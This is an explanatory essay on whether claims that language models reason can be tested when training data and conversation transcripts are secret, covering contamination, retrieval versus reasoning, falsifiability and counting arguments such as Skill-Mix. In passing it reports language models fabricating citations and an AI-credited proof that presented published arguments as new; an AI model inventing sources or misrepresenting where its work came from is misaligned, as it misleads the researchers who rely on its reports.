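# Can claims that language models reason be tested when their training data is secret?

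## What is claimed, what is hidden, and what falsifiability requires

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers adjust it on a very large body of text, called the training data or corpus, until its predictions are good. Many developers say that their models reason, meaning that the models reach answers by combining steps rather than repeating a solution they were given. Critics reply that a model can appear to reason when it is reproducing a solution from its training data or following hints from the user. Outsiders can rarely check who is right, because most developers publish neither the training data nor the full record of the conversations behind a result.

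A dispute from August 2026 has all these parts. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published ten new results in mathematics and computer science and credited them to an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. One result showed that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine into another and each has a reverse. It is sofic if simpler groups approximate it in a certain faithful way, and nobody had known whether every group is sofic. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that people had helped prepare the manuscripts but that its system had generated the arguments. With each solution, it released what it called the model's "narration of its thinking process".

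Specialists who worked through the manuscripts recognised some of the material. The journalist Joseph Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that Astra's key step towards the non-sofic group combined ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019. Another of the ten results, a bound on how densely balls can fill a high-dimensional space, depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. The manuscript presented that argument as the model's own, and Miller said the pattern pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI has since revised the announcement, which at first said there had been no progress on any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

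The dispute is about where the proofs came from, and it doesn't put their correctness in doubt. Astra also wrote each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a checked proof is correct whatever its origin.

### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers web pages, books, papers and program code, splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The finished model contains no library of documents, but a passage can still be recoverable from the weights, especially if it occurred many times in the training data.

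Later stages of training use smaller, more carefully selected material, such as model answers, people's ratings, and problems with checkable solutions. In a privacy brochure, OpenAI lists AI trainers, employees, testers who probe its models for faults, and users (depending on their settings) among the people whose feedback goes into its models.

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text ends, so a problem published later should be new to the model. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* reports a small experiment by Horace He in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before its 2021 cutoff and none out of ten from after it. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 had memorized the older solutions, but the sample was small, the newer problems may have been harder, and GPT-4 is a poor guide to the models of 2026. A cutoff also doesn't guarantee that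 later problems are new to a model, because the later stages of training may include newer text.

Developers have reasons to keep their training corpora secret, including competition, copyright suits and user privacy. Even a published corpus would be hard to inspect. It can run to trillions of tokens, and the solution to a given problem may appear in it in another notation or language. A search for matching strings will miss these semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test problem or its solution but different wording.

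### Two roles of interaction logs

An interaction log is a stored record of exchanges with a model, and it may show how a result was produced. The transcript of a result is the complete log behind it, including failed attempts and human hints.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions listed in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of about 10,000 agents, meaning copies of a model that work with tools and exchange messages. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations (the same equations without viscosity), staff moved others over to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution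 into their prompts. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to carry useful insights between groups, including to the group that found the proof. The summary shows that people steered the search at several points, but nobody could say how much each intervention contributed without reading the 2.7 million messages that agents sent on this problem.

Interaction logs raise a separate worry because they can also become training data. An evaluator who tests a model on secret problems has to send them to the developer's servers, and if the developer later trains on that log, the problems are no longer secret from the next model. If the evaluator also typed in corrections, the log may reveal the solutions too. Unpublished research can enter training data in the same way. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic,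 had been working on closely related fluid problems. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster asked whether private material in Codex could have contributed to the proof. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release and that the effort had accessed no specific user data. It added that it "cannot rule out", though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. In October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) reported that the pair accused OpenAI of ripping off unpublished work.

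The statement that no agent looked up a file during the search describes how the proof was found, but leaves open what went into the weights beforehand. Andreas Thom, a group theorist in Dresden and a co-author of the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic result, had run into the same gap a month earlier. He and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom asked OpenAI whether those sessions had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. He received a one-line denial, which in his view answered only the second question. Thom had switched off training on his chats on June 29, but that setting does not affect earlier ones. He does not claim to have proof that the sessions were used, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

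Perhaps OpenAI could not easily give a better answer. Axios reports that the company does not train on business customers' conversations by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. OpenAI says it removes identifying information from the rest before training, so that nothing links the data to individuals. This protects users, but it also means that nobody can look up a mathematician's name to see whether the chats were included, although a search by content might still work. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the Navier–Stokes affair, said one of his long-standing frustrations is that he cannot tell what a lab means by data "used to improve model performance".

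### Memorization, retrieval and reasoning

Testing whether language models reason first requires defining the terms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorization narrowly as the ability to reproduce a previously seen token sequence almost exactly. Memorization typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. The guide places what it calls comprehension above memorization, and defines it as learned associations between tokens that survive a paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search.

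They define reasoning as a search for a connection, through intermediate concepts, between the concepts in the question and those in the answer. In their formal version, the system computes a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*) from an input *x*, then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on, and halts at the first step *k* at which a stopping condition *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) holds. A process with several steps counts as reasoning only if the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend on what the system has found so far.

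Take 23 + 37. Someone who adds in columns gets 10 from 3 + 7, writes 0, carries 1, gets 6 from 2 + 3 + 1, and stops because no columns remain. The carry affects what happens in the next column and the length of the numbers determines when to stop, so this fits the definition. But a system trained on the string "23 + 37 = 60" would also print 60, and so would one trained on thousands of similar sums that filled in the most likely ending. The answer alone doesn't show which of the three methods produced it. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that some early GPT-style models did much better on sums whose numbers were frequent in their training data, which we wouldn't expect from a system that adds in columns.

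What counts as reasoning can also depend on how much practice a model has had. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and may have to search for a solution to the fourth. A model that has seen 10,000 may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next one, even though it has never seen that particular question. They call this task contamination and distinguish it from the worse case, usually just called contamination, in which the training data cont
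ain the test problems, near-copies of them, or their solutions.

Memorization is too narrow a term for the disputes of 2026, because nobody accuses Astra of copying Miller's paper token by token. The broader term, retrieval, means producing an answer by reproducing or lightly adapting a solution in the training data, for example by changing the notation or translating from German. To claim that a model reasoned is to claim that it combined steps that its training data did not already contain as a ready-made solution, and therefore that it did not retrieve the answer.

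That definition depends on the word "lightly", which may not mark a sharp line. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* quotes Wu and colleagues, who concluded from their experiments that memorization and reasoning "co-exist in a continuum". The non-sofic proof falls somewhere between the two. If its ideas came from two published papers but nobody had combined them in this way, then the model retrieved the ideas but not the combination. Howlett attributes the success to a superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces, while Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". They could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. A testable claim would have to name the step that the model is supposed to have supplied.

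### Four levels of access

The answer alone does not show where it came from. Someone who wants to know whether Astra took Miller's argument from the 2016 paper therefore depends heavily on what else the developer lets outsiders see.

Outsiders who can only query the model might type in the opening of the paper to see whether the model continues it word for word, or alter the problem to see whether the answer changes as it should. A long verbatim continuation would be strong evidence that the paper was in the corpus. The absence of one would show little, because a model can retain an argument without its wording. In August 2026 the public could not run either test, because Astra was still internal and OpenAI had chosen which outputs to publish.

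Some developers also report token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each token at each position. An outsider can then compare the probability of Miller's exact sentences with that of equally good paraphrases. If the published wording is markedly more probable, that suggests the model was exposed to it. Trying to tell statistically whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference.

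Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow more. An outsider can run a frozen copy, so unannounced updates can't affect repeated tests. They can also train the model further, and measure or alter its internal computation while it works on a problem. But they still lack a list of what the model was trained on. For many of the leading systems, outsiders don't have even this much access because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the developers share neither weights nor internal activations.

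With an open-data model, the outsider has both the weights and the training corpus, and can search the corpus for the paper. Finding it would show that the model could have retrieved the argument, but not that it did. If the paper weren't there, the corpus could still contain the same argument in different words. The most direct check would be to retrain the model without the paper and see whether it still produces the proof, but for a large model that costs about as much as the original training.

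The transcript has to be considered separately at every level of access, because an outsider could have the weights and the entire corpus and still not know what a human typed in the hour before the proof appeared.

### What a refutable claim needs

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would refute it, but "It will rain here some day" is not, because no run of dry days counts against it. The charge that a solution "must have been in the training data somewhere" has the same problem as the second forecast when nobody can search the data, because ruling out one suspected source always leaves others. If the developer opens the corpus, the charge becomes refutable, at least for close copies, because a search could find none.

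A reasoning claim has the opposite logical form. It implies that the training data contained no ready-made solution, so a single document can count against it. Miller's paper counts against the idea that Astra worked out the central sphere-packing argument for itself if the paper was in Astra's training data. That is very likely for a published paper, but it is an assumption.

Such assumptions are always present, a point made by the physicist Pierre Duhem in 1906, later widened by the philosopher W. V. Quine, and now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. A hypothesis *H* yields a prediction *O* only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*. If *O* fails to appear, *H* and *A* cannot both be true, but logic alone does not determine which to reject. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption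 that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed as well, and they tried to explain it with another planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory later showed that Newton's was at fault.

For language models, the troublesome assumption is usually that the problem was not in the training data. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, before it announced a high score on them for its model o3. When Fortune (2025) covered the affair that January, OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used this access in training o3. Anyone who took the score as evidence of reasoning relied on an assumption that only OpenAI could check. Taking a low score as evidence against reasoning would also have required assumptions, for instance that the model had enough room to work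 the problems out.

Popper requires only that a claim could fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing is more useful here because it also takes into account how likely a false claim would have been to pass. As Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, passing a test supports a claim to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the flaw, had there been one. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. In the early 1900s, Hans correctly tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof in front of many audiences. These shows were poor tests, however many there were, because the questioner knew the answer and a horse that only watched the questioner's posture would also have passed. When the psychologist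 Oskar Pfungst brought in questioners who did not know the answer, Hans failed.

Coston describes a related test, the negative control, in which researchers look for an effect where it should be absent. Economists, for example, check whether the supposed effect of a law appears before the law came into force. Researchers could test a language model in the same way by deleting the question from a multiple-choice item and leaving the options. If the model still picks the right option, it is not getting its answer from the question.

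The severity of a test depends on the probability of passing it if the claim is false. For 23 + 37, that probability is close to one because a model that only retrieves will almost certainly print 60, so a correct answer is hardly evidence of reasoning. For a harder problem, the probability depends on what the training corpus contains. An outsider who cannot see the corpus has to estimate the probability some other way or do without an estimate. For this reason, Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims of reasoning cannot currently be refuted.

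## The argument that claims of reasoning cannot be refuted

Mossel, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Refutability Gap* in January 2026 and revised it in June. He accepts that computers have long been useful to science, as when a program worked through the cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem. He objects to newer reports whose main message is that a language model discovers things and reasons much as people do. In his view, such claims aren't scientific because they fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable.

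The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim is scientific only if it is refutable.
2. A claim is refutable only if the people who make it disclose enough for others to reproduce the experiment.
3. People who claim that language models reason do not disclose enough.
4. So their claims are not scientific.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Mossel takes premise 1 from Popper and supports premise 3 with four "pitfalls". He gives one sentence to premise 2, which is the weakest of the three. Nobody appears to have published a reply to Mossel, so the objections below are not any critic's stated position.

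### The four pitfalls

The first pitfall is that outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly new finding was already in the secret training data. Mossel adds that even access to the data might not be enough, because the finding could be there in another language or formulation.

Developers also keep updating their models, so the model that produced a result may no longer exist in the same form. Even the original team, with a complete transcript, may then be unable to repeat its experiment.

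The transcripts that would show how much of a discovery came from the scientists' prompts are also missing. Many chat systems carry summaries from one conversation into the next, so Mossel asks for the context of every chat that contributed to a result. Developers and outsiders don't always agree on what counts as a record. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company had released the model's chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of Codex.

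The last pitfall is that researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved with the same resources and no AI. This is a serious gap in any claim that AI speeds up research, but it matters less to whether a model reasoned. A proof that a model found on its thousandth attempt may contain as much reasoning as one it found on its first, unless the attempts were so many and so varied that luck could explain the success.

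In June Mossel added a charge of plagiarism. He argues that researchers increasingly use language models to draft and even derive material that recycles existing literature without the citations that would reveal the reuse. He calls this automated plagiarism because it results from how the models generate text and requires no bad intent from the researcher. A model keeps no record of which documents a passage draws on, and when users ask for references, it may invent them. Mossel cites Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 citations from ChatGPT and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated. Both models are now long out of date, but Mossel also argues that even when a system looks up documents before it answers, its bibliography may misstate the sources it used.

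The revision also sets out two narratives about language models, one in which they synthesize the written record into new science and one in which they rephrase other people's work on an industrial scale. Mossel observes that the same lemma can count as evidence for either narrative, depending on whether somebody can find a near-duplicate in the training data. He mentions IBM's Granite code models as one exception to the general secrecy about training data, and calls for statistical tests.

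### Whether refutation requires disclosure

Premise 2 conflates the logic of falsifiability with its application. Popper distinguished the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*. Logically, one genuine counterexample refutes a universal claim. In practice, an apparent counterexample may come from a faulty measurement or a biased observer, so scientists rarely drop a theory because of one. Reproducibility is a matter of application. If a model fails a test once and nobody can repeat the failure, critics have little evidence against the claim that it reasons, but the claim is still falsifiable because it ruled that failure out.

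Some claims are easy to refute without any disclosure. If a company says that its chatbot always multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly, anyone can refute this by finding two numbers that the chatbot gets wrong. Disclosure doesn't help with some other claims. One of the reports that Mossel criticises credits language models with "some level of general intelligence". Even if a developer published every weight, document and conversation behind a model, nobody could refute this claim, because nobody has said what a model without general intelligence would be unable to do.

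Mossel's own examples of inflated claims are also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Google DeepMind reported in 2022 that its system AlphaTensor had discovered new algorithms for multiplying matrices, and Mossel writes that two mathematicians then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In 2023 a study credited another system, GNoME, with 2.2 million new crystal structures. Chemists later objected that many of these were unstable or were trivial variations on known compounds. In both cases outsiders tested a published claim and found fault with part of it without needing the training data.

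Mossel could answer that neither system is a language model and that both disputes were about outputs, which anyone can inspect. His argument would then cover only claims about how a model reached its output. That position is more defensible, but it doesn't fit the third case he cites. GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' scores fell. He takes this as strong evidence that the models were retrieving approximately rather than reasoning. If he is right, outsiders can find evidence against a claim about how a model reached its output by giving the model questions.

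A better defence of premise 2 starts from what Popper called basic statements, the reports of observations that can refute a theory. Each has the form "there is an *X* at *Y*", and different people must be able to test it. "There is a proof that a non-sofic group exists in Astra's training data" has roughly this form, and if it were true it would count heavily against the claim that Astra worked out the proof for itself. But only OpenAI can check. Popper compared accepting a basic statement to a jury's verdict, which the jurors reach by following known rules and which a later court can overturn. When the corpus is secret, the jury has only one party's word, as Thom did when OpenAI sent him a one-line denial.

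The secrecy of the training data is an obstacle to testing the claim about Astra, but the claim is still falsifiable in principle. Before 1959 nobody had seen the far side of the Moon, yet a statement about its craters was falsifiable. The comparison is generous to developers, since no one in 1950 could have photographed the far side, whereas OpenAI could start searching its corpus today. That search would test the claim at least for close copies. Outsiders can't run it now, but a court order or a change of company policy could remove the obstacle without changing the claim.

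Developers update their models constantly, so a critic who refutes a claim about one model may find that the developer has moved on to the next. Frozen copies of open-weight models remove this problem, but only for claims about those models, and the most ambitious claims concern models whose weights are secret. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck about an Apple study in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on certain puzzles, he called the results wrong and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Other researchers in the same article accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Bubeck's answer can still be tested, because he said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, and anyone with access to one of them can rerun the puzzles.

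### What form the claim takes

Claims of reasoning, which Mossel treats as a single group, differ in logical form and in what could refute them. "Some language model can reason" is an existential statement, like the forecast that it will rain here some day. One clear case would establish it, but no number of failures could refute it, because another model, prompt or problem might still produce a success. Popper held that purely existential statements can be verified but not falsified.

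Mossel's conclusion is therefore right about the claim that some language model can reason, but not because of secrecy. The claim would be just as irrefutable if every developer published everything. Secrecy does make the claim harder to verify, because showing a clear case of reasoning requires ruling out retrieval.

The claim "This proof is new to the model" has the opposite form. One document could refute it, but no search could establish it beyond doubt as long as paraphrases count. Mossel rightly complains that outsiders can't verify novelty, but Popper required scientific claims to be refutable, not verifiable. By his standard a claim of novelty is scientific, even though outsiders are badly placed to test it.

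Most useful claims about models fall between "some" and "all", such as "Model *M* solves at least 70% of unpublished problems of class *C*". No finite number of failures strictly refutes this claim, because a good model could have a long run of bad luck. Popper's remedy was to set the criteria for refutation in advance. Suppose a tester draws 50 problems at random from the class and announces that 26 or fewer correct answers will count as a refutation. A model that solved 70% of the class would score that low in about one test in 180. If *M* scores 26, its developer can still blame bad luck, but few people would have reason to believe it.

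Loose claims can often be rewritten this way. For example, "*M* can reason about mathematics" might become "The version of *M* that its developer froze on 1 December solves at least 70% of a set of problems that named mathematicians wrote after that date and showed to nobody, with one attempt at each and no human help." Anyone with access to the frozen version can test this claim, but it is about performance. Inferring reasoning from that performance requires assuming that *M* could not have solved the problems by lightly adapting solutions in its training data. If *M* was trained on 10,000 problems of the same type, that assumption is doubtful even when every test problem is new.

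The claim "Astra discovered the proof" is about a single past event, so it has to be rewritten differently, to name a specific step. For the non-sofic group, it could become "nothing in Astra's training data combined the ideas of the 2016 and 2019 papers in this way, and no person suggested the combination before the model wrote it down." One document or message that did so would refute this. A full test requires both the training data and the transcript, but outsiders can partly test the claim by searching the published literature. Specialists who did that with another of OpenAI's results found Miller's paper.

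Mossel aimed his point about counterfactuals at claims like "AI speeds up mathematical research". A testable version is that mathematicians given access to *M* by lottery settle more problems from a fixed list in three months than colleagues without access. A large trial in which the two groups did equally well would count against the claim. Such a trial would supply the comparison that Mossel finds missing, without anyone needing to see the training data. Even a positive result would not show that *M* reasons, because a very good retrieval system could also speed up research.

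### The opposite claim

Mossel's standard applies equally to the claim that a model merely retrieved its answer. The claim that the answer was somewhere in the training data is also an existential statement, although a corpus is finite, so in principle someone could search all of it. Whether finding nothing would refute the claim depends on what the critic would count as a match for the answer.

Mossel's remark about other languages and formulations creates a problem for the critic. Suppose a developer opens its corpus and a search for the proof finds nothing. The critic can say that the proof was there in other words. If a search for paraphrases also fails, the critic can say that it may have been in Russian, or in the notation of another field. If specialists rule those out, the critic can say that the pieces of the proof were spread over several documents. Popper complained that Marxists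 had rescued their theory in a similar way, by adding a new hypothesis whenever a prediction failed. The critic's last reply, however, gives up the original charge. If the model assembled the proof from pieces in several documents, it combined steps that nobody had supplied to it as a ready-made solution, which is what the reasoning claim asserted.

The charge becomes testable once the critic says what a search of the corpus should find or which tests the model should fail. A critic could predict that the corpus contains a document from which a specialist could write out the key step within an hour, without adding an idea of their own. A critic with no access to the corpus could predict that the model will fail if someone changes the problem so that the published solution no longer works but an equally short one does. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. A critic who will make neither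 is making a claim that cannot be refuted, as is an enthusiast who says that some model, somewhere, can reason.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a more specific version of the retrieval claim. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training corpus, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text a model writes before its answer works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It can help without describing any real chain of reasoning, if it makes a good answer more likely to come next.

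Unlike the bare charge, this hypothesis has testable consequences. If the words are only a memory aid, replacing them with incorrect or irrelevant ones should sometimes do little harm, and Kambhampati's laboratory reported such a result in 2025 for one formal reasoning task. He also expects models to fail beyond what he calls an inference horizon, the limit of the step-by-step work for which their training has prepared them, because most of the time they probably haven't learned the general procedure. But newer models have pushed this horizon further out, and if it can be located only after a model fails, every success falls within it by definition. To make the hypothesis refutable, Kambhampati would have to state in advance roughly how many steps a particular model can manage on a particular type of puzzle. That is hard to do when the training set is secret, so secrecy also makes the critics'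 better theories harder to test.

Bubeck's view that the model reasons "like a human would" also needs to be made testable. He told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more interesting than discounting it because of how they do it. That priority is sensible for someone who wants theorems, but it leaves open what observation would lead him to say that a model had reached a correct answer some other way.

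### Defining reasoning by its relations to other measures

The rewritten claims so far replace "reasoning" with something easier to observe, such as a score or the origin of a step. A sceptic may reasonably ask whether they are still about reasoning. Psychologists have faced this problem with human abilities for decades. They cannot observe reasoning ability directly, so they have to argue that a given test measures it. If the argument succeeds, they say the test has construct validity.

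Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of how to establish construct validity for language models. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding at present, because researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models but have found nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to define reasoning. He prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They defined an ability by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between that ability,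 other abilities and observable test results.

For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. It places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. The reasoning tasks include continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?), judging syllogisms and planning several moves ahead. A researcher writes down the network, then builds a test for each task. Two independently designed tests of the same task should give similar results. If people will use the scores to choose a model for a job, such as filling in tax forms, the scores should predict how well the model does it. The researcher uses a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and compares it with scores for other abilities across many models. The reasoning score should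 rise and fall with the working memory score and be unrelated to the emotional intelligence score.

The network thus defines "reasoning" by a set of statistical predictions, any of which can fail. A failed prediction counts first against the claim that a particular benchmark measures reasoning. If scores rise as much with emotional intelligence as with working memory, the benchmark probably measures something broader, and a high score on it is poor evidence that a model reasons.

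Freiesleben cites some studies suggesting that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the theory expects these abilities to go together. He treats this as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem, because the reasoning tests may be bad, the theory may not fit language models, or both. He would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable, but if researchers repair the tests or revise the theory's network of expected relations after every mismatch, no result can refute the claim that models reason. Freiesleben also notes that changing the network changes the meaning of "reasoning". To keep the claim refutable, researchers would have to say beforehand which relations they will not revise and how large a mismatch they will accept.

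The network is also difficult to transfer from people to models, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve at almost everything together. Emotional intelligence and reasoning may well correlate across models even if quite different processes produce them. A good fit with the network would not rule out retrieval either. Freiesleben warns that training corpora may contain many psychological test items, in which case a test may measure memory of the answers. Models that had memorized the tests to different degrees could show many of the expected correlations, because those with the most memorized answers would do best on both reasoning and working memory. To separate reasoning from retrieval, the network would need a relation that holds for one but not the other, for instance that a model's success on an item should not depend on how often similar items occur in its training data.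 For most leading models, only the developer can count how often those items occur.

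## What can be calculated without seeing the training data

Outsiders who cannot search a training corpus can still calculate limits on what it could contain and how much of it a model could have retained. The calculations depend on assumptions, such as the size of the corpus, but outsiders can debate most of these without the developer's help.

### The score on unseen problems

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test, and a critic suspects that some of the questions were in its training data. Let *s* be the total score, *c* the share of questions the model had seen, and *u* its score on the rest. The assumption that helps the critic most is that the model got every seen question right. In that case *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*u*, which gives

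*u* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If a model scored 90% on a test and had seen 30% of the questions in training, it must have answered at least 86% of the unseen ones correctly. If it had seen 80%, that minimum falls to 50%, and at 90% it falls to zero, because memory alone would explain the score. These minimums assume the model recalled the answer to every question it had seen. If it had seen 80% of the questions but recalled only 95% of those answers, it would have needed 70% on the rest to reach the same score.

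To use the formula, a critic has to estimate *c*, the share of test questions the model had already seen. Attributing the whole 90% score to memory means claiming that the model had seen 90% of the questions, or 87% if the test is multiple choice with four options and the model guessed the rest. If the critic accepts that *c* is at most 0.3, the model must have scored at least about 86% on unseen questions. The dispute is then about the highest plausible value of *c*.

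That ceiling depends on the test. It is low for questions written last week and kept private, and may be close to 1 for an old exam with published answers. It also depends on what counts as seen. It is lowest if only exact copies count, and higher if semantic duplicates count too. Such duplicates are hard to find, as Mossel warns, so even a full search would give only a minimum for *c*. If a question counts as seen whenever the model has trained on others of the same type, *c* may be 1, which would make the formula uninformative.

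### Counting the possible problems

A tester can make *c* negligible by drawing problems at random from a large enough set. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ numbers with 20 digits, so there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of them to multiply. A corpus of 10¹⁴ tokens could hold at most 10¹⁴ products, even if each took up a single token. The chance that the corpus contains a randomly chosen product is at most about one in 8 × 10²⁵.

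The argument fails for small numbers. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large corpus could contain every such sum, including 23 + 37, many times over. By the same crude count, 10¹⁴ tokens could hold all products of two seven-digit numbers but only about 1% of the products of two eight-digit numbers. The real threshold is probably much lower, because a written product takes several tokens and multiplication tables make up very little of the web.

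The tester has to let a computer pick the numbers, since people tend to pick familiar ones, and make sure that the model cannot use a calculator or run code. If the model then gives the right product, it must have worked it out somehow. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of example against researchers who treat a model's ability to produce a string as proof that it memorized the string: a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum was not in its training data.

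### Random combinations of language skills

Possible questions are harder to count in language than in arithmetic. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried to count them in *Skill-Mix*, using a writing test built from 101 skills, such as metaphor, red herring and spatial reasoning, and 100 topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each question, they drew *k* skills and one topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences on that topic. When they answered four-skill questions themselves, they took more than seven minutes per question on average.

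In one example the topic was duelling, and the skills were metaphor, everyday physics, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a single case) and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote a duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel" and said his victory was as certain as an object's fall. He reasoned that he was nimble because most renowned duellists are, and claimed that only uneven ground could make him lose.

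The test grew out of a theory in Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They describe a network that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it, and assume that these skills are combined at random. They also assume that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions fall in proportion to its excess prediction error, the part of the error that doesn't come from the unpredictability of language itself. From these assumptions they prove that when the excess error halves, the guaranteed level of competence on pairs of skills rises to what it was on single skills. Under a typical scaling law (a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data), halving the excess error takes a model about ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. Since there can be far more combinations of skills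 than texts in the corpus, a model that is competent on even 10% of the combinations must be competent on some that weren't in its training data. But a sceptic would dispute the theory's assumption that nobody can understand a text linked to five skills without using all five.

Yu and colleagues' list is too short for counting alone to settle the matter. After they removed 17 common skills, the remaining 84 allow about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. RedPajama, the open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that they used as a stand-in for GPT-4's secret one, has up to 50 billion sentences, so it has room for all of them. They therefore also had to estimate how rare the skills are. They had GPT-4 label samples of text, and concluded that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the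 expected number of passages with a given five skills and topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07.

So the corpus contains at most about 7% of the combinations of five skills and 0.1% of those of six. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the combinations of five skills and 8% of those of six. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, new combinations must account for about five of its 12 percentage points with five skills and nearly all of its successes with six. No other model in the study passed this test.

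In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called this the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender, which describes language models as stitching together text they have seen without reference to its meaning.

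The margin for five skills is small, though. GPT-4's 12% comes from at most 100 combinations, so its true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. It also counts the best of three attempts at each combination. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, assumes a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which raises the limit to 11%, and adds that GPT-4 may have been trained on more.

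Two other assumptions, about passage length and the independence of skills, matter even more. Yu and colleagues measured how often skills appear in passages of three sentences, but an answer may have four sentences when there are five skills, and five when there are six. Longer passages have room for more skills. They also verified independence only for pairs of skills, and skills can cluster in a text, such as a web page that explains a dozen fallacies with examples. The table shows the largest share of combinations that the corpus could contain, recalculated after changing one assumption at a time.

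| Assumption | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' own estimate | 7% | 0.1% |
| Corpus of 2 trillion tokens | 11% | 0.2% |
| Skills more frequent in proportion to passage length | 29% | 2% |
| Every skill after the first twice as likely | no limit | 3% |
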